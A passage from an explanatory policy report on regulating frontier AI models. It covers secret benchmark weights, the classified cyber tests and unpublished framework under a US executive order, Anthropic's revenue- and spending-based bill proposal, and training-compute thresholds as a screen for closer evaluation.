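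The weights only have to be secret until the developer has finished its model. A regulator could deposit them with a court or an auditor before testing and publish them afterwards. Outsiders could then check the calculation, and the deposit would prove that nobody had chosen the weights after seeing the results. World Bank staff, by contrast, were able to choose changes of method after seeing the results. Developers would still have to prepare for a legal duty without knowing exactly when it applied.

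### Classified tests and their critics

The American executive order goes much further, because the government may never publish its cyber tests or their threshold. The security case for secrecy is reasonable. Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that classification keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Publishing realistic cyber tests might also reveal attack methods that still work. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen.

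Hickok objects that nobody outside the agencies can tell how they set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. By contrast, regulators of medicines and vehicles use published criteria and keep records that courts can review. A developer's own staff who lack a security clearance may not learn why their model qualified.

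The secrecy also affects developers unevenly. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework that sets out how companies work with the agencies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the government to publish the framework. The security argument for secrecy hardly applies here, because the framework isn't classified. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

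Outsiders can check tests without making them public. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that research centres with security clearances, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. The federation acknowledges that another step would take time and resources. The centres also work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose tests they were checking. They could still catch a broken test run or a faulty question, which no one outside government can do now.

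### Rules based on the developer

A law can avoid using capability scores by covering developers above a certain size, as Anthropic suggested in June 2026. The rules would cover a company that trains very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

Accountants can check revenue and spending, and there are no test questions to leak. Gaming is also more expensive. A developer might fall below a composite threshold by having its model answer a few questions wrong, but to stay below $500 million in revenue it would have to give up income or hide it. Companies might still split into smaller firms or move revenue between them, so the law would have to count related companies together. Some might also stop growing just below the limit, much as Japanese carmakers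 made cars just heavier than the weight cut-offs.

The larger gap is that small developers with dangerous models could escape coverage. A company could distil a leading model for a few million dollars, release the result for free and stay well below both limits. A rich company, meanwhile, would be covered even if its very large model turned out to be harmless.

That second error matters less in Anthropic's plan, because size determines only which developers face closer inspection. Those developers would test their models and have outside evaluators review them. The government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of extreme harm. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the outcome, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Evaluators would still want to be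 hired again, however. The bill is an early draft from a company it would regulate, and as of October 2026 Congress had passed no federal AI law.

### Compute as the first filter

Anthropic's rule also needs a way to decide which models are "very large", and training compute is the obvious candidate. Compute's weaknesses as a measure of capability are serious if it determines a model's legal status, but less so if it only selects models for examination. A large but inefficient model that crosses the threshold gets an unnecessary examination, and the regulator can then clear it.

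Training compute also suits this role because a developer can estimate the total before training begins, which lets the regulator prepare its tests before the model exists. In the last weeks before release, the developer could lower a test result but not the compute total.

The filter has to be lenient, for the same reason as any other screen. As training methods improve, a threshold fixed at 10^25 operations lets through increasingly capable models each year. Lowering it would keep the filter working but require more small developers to pay for at least a basic set of tests.

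No realistic compute threshold will catch every distilled model. Regulators could use a composite score to identify those it misses, since the AI Act already allows the Commission to designate models below the threshold. Anyone can run public benchmarks on a released model, and an index that is wrong by a few points is still accurate enough for choosing which models to examine more closely. But this check comes after release, and the regulator can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.
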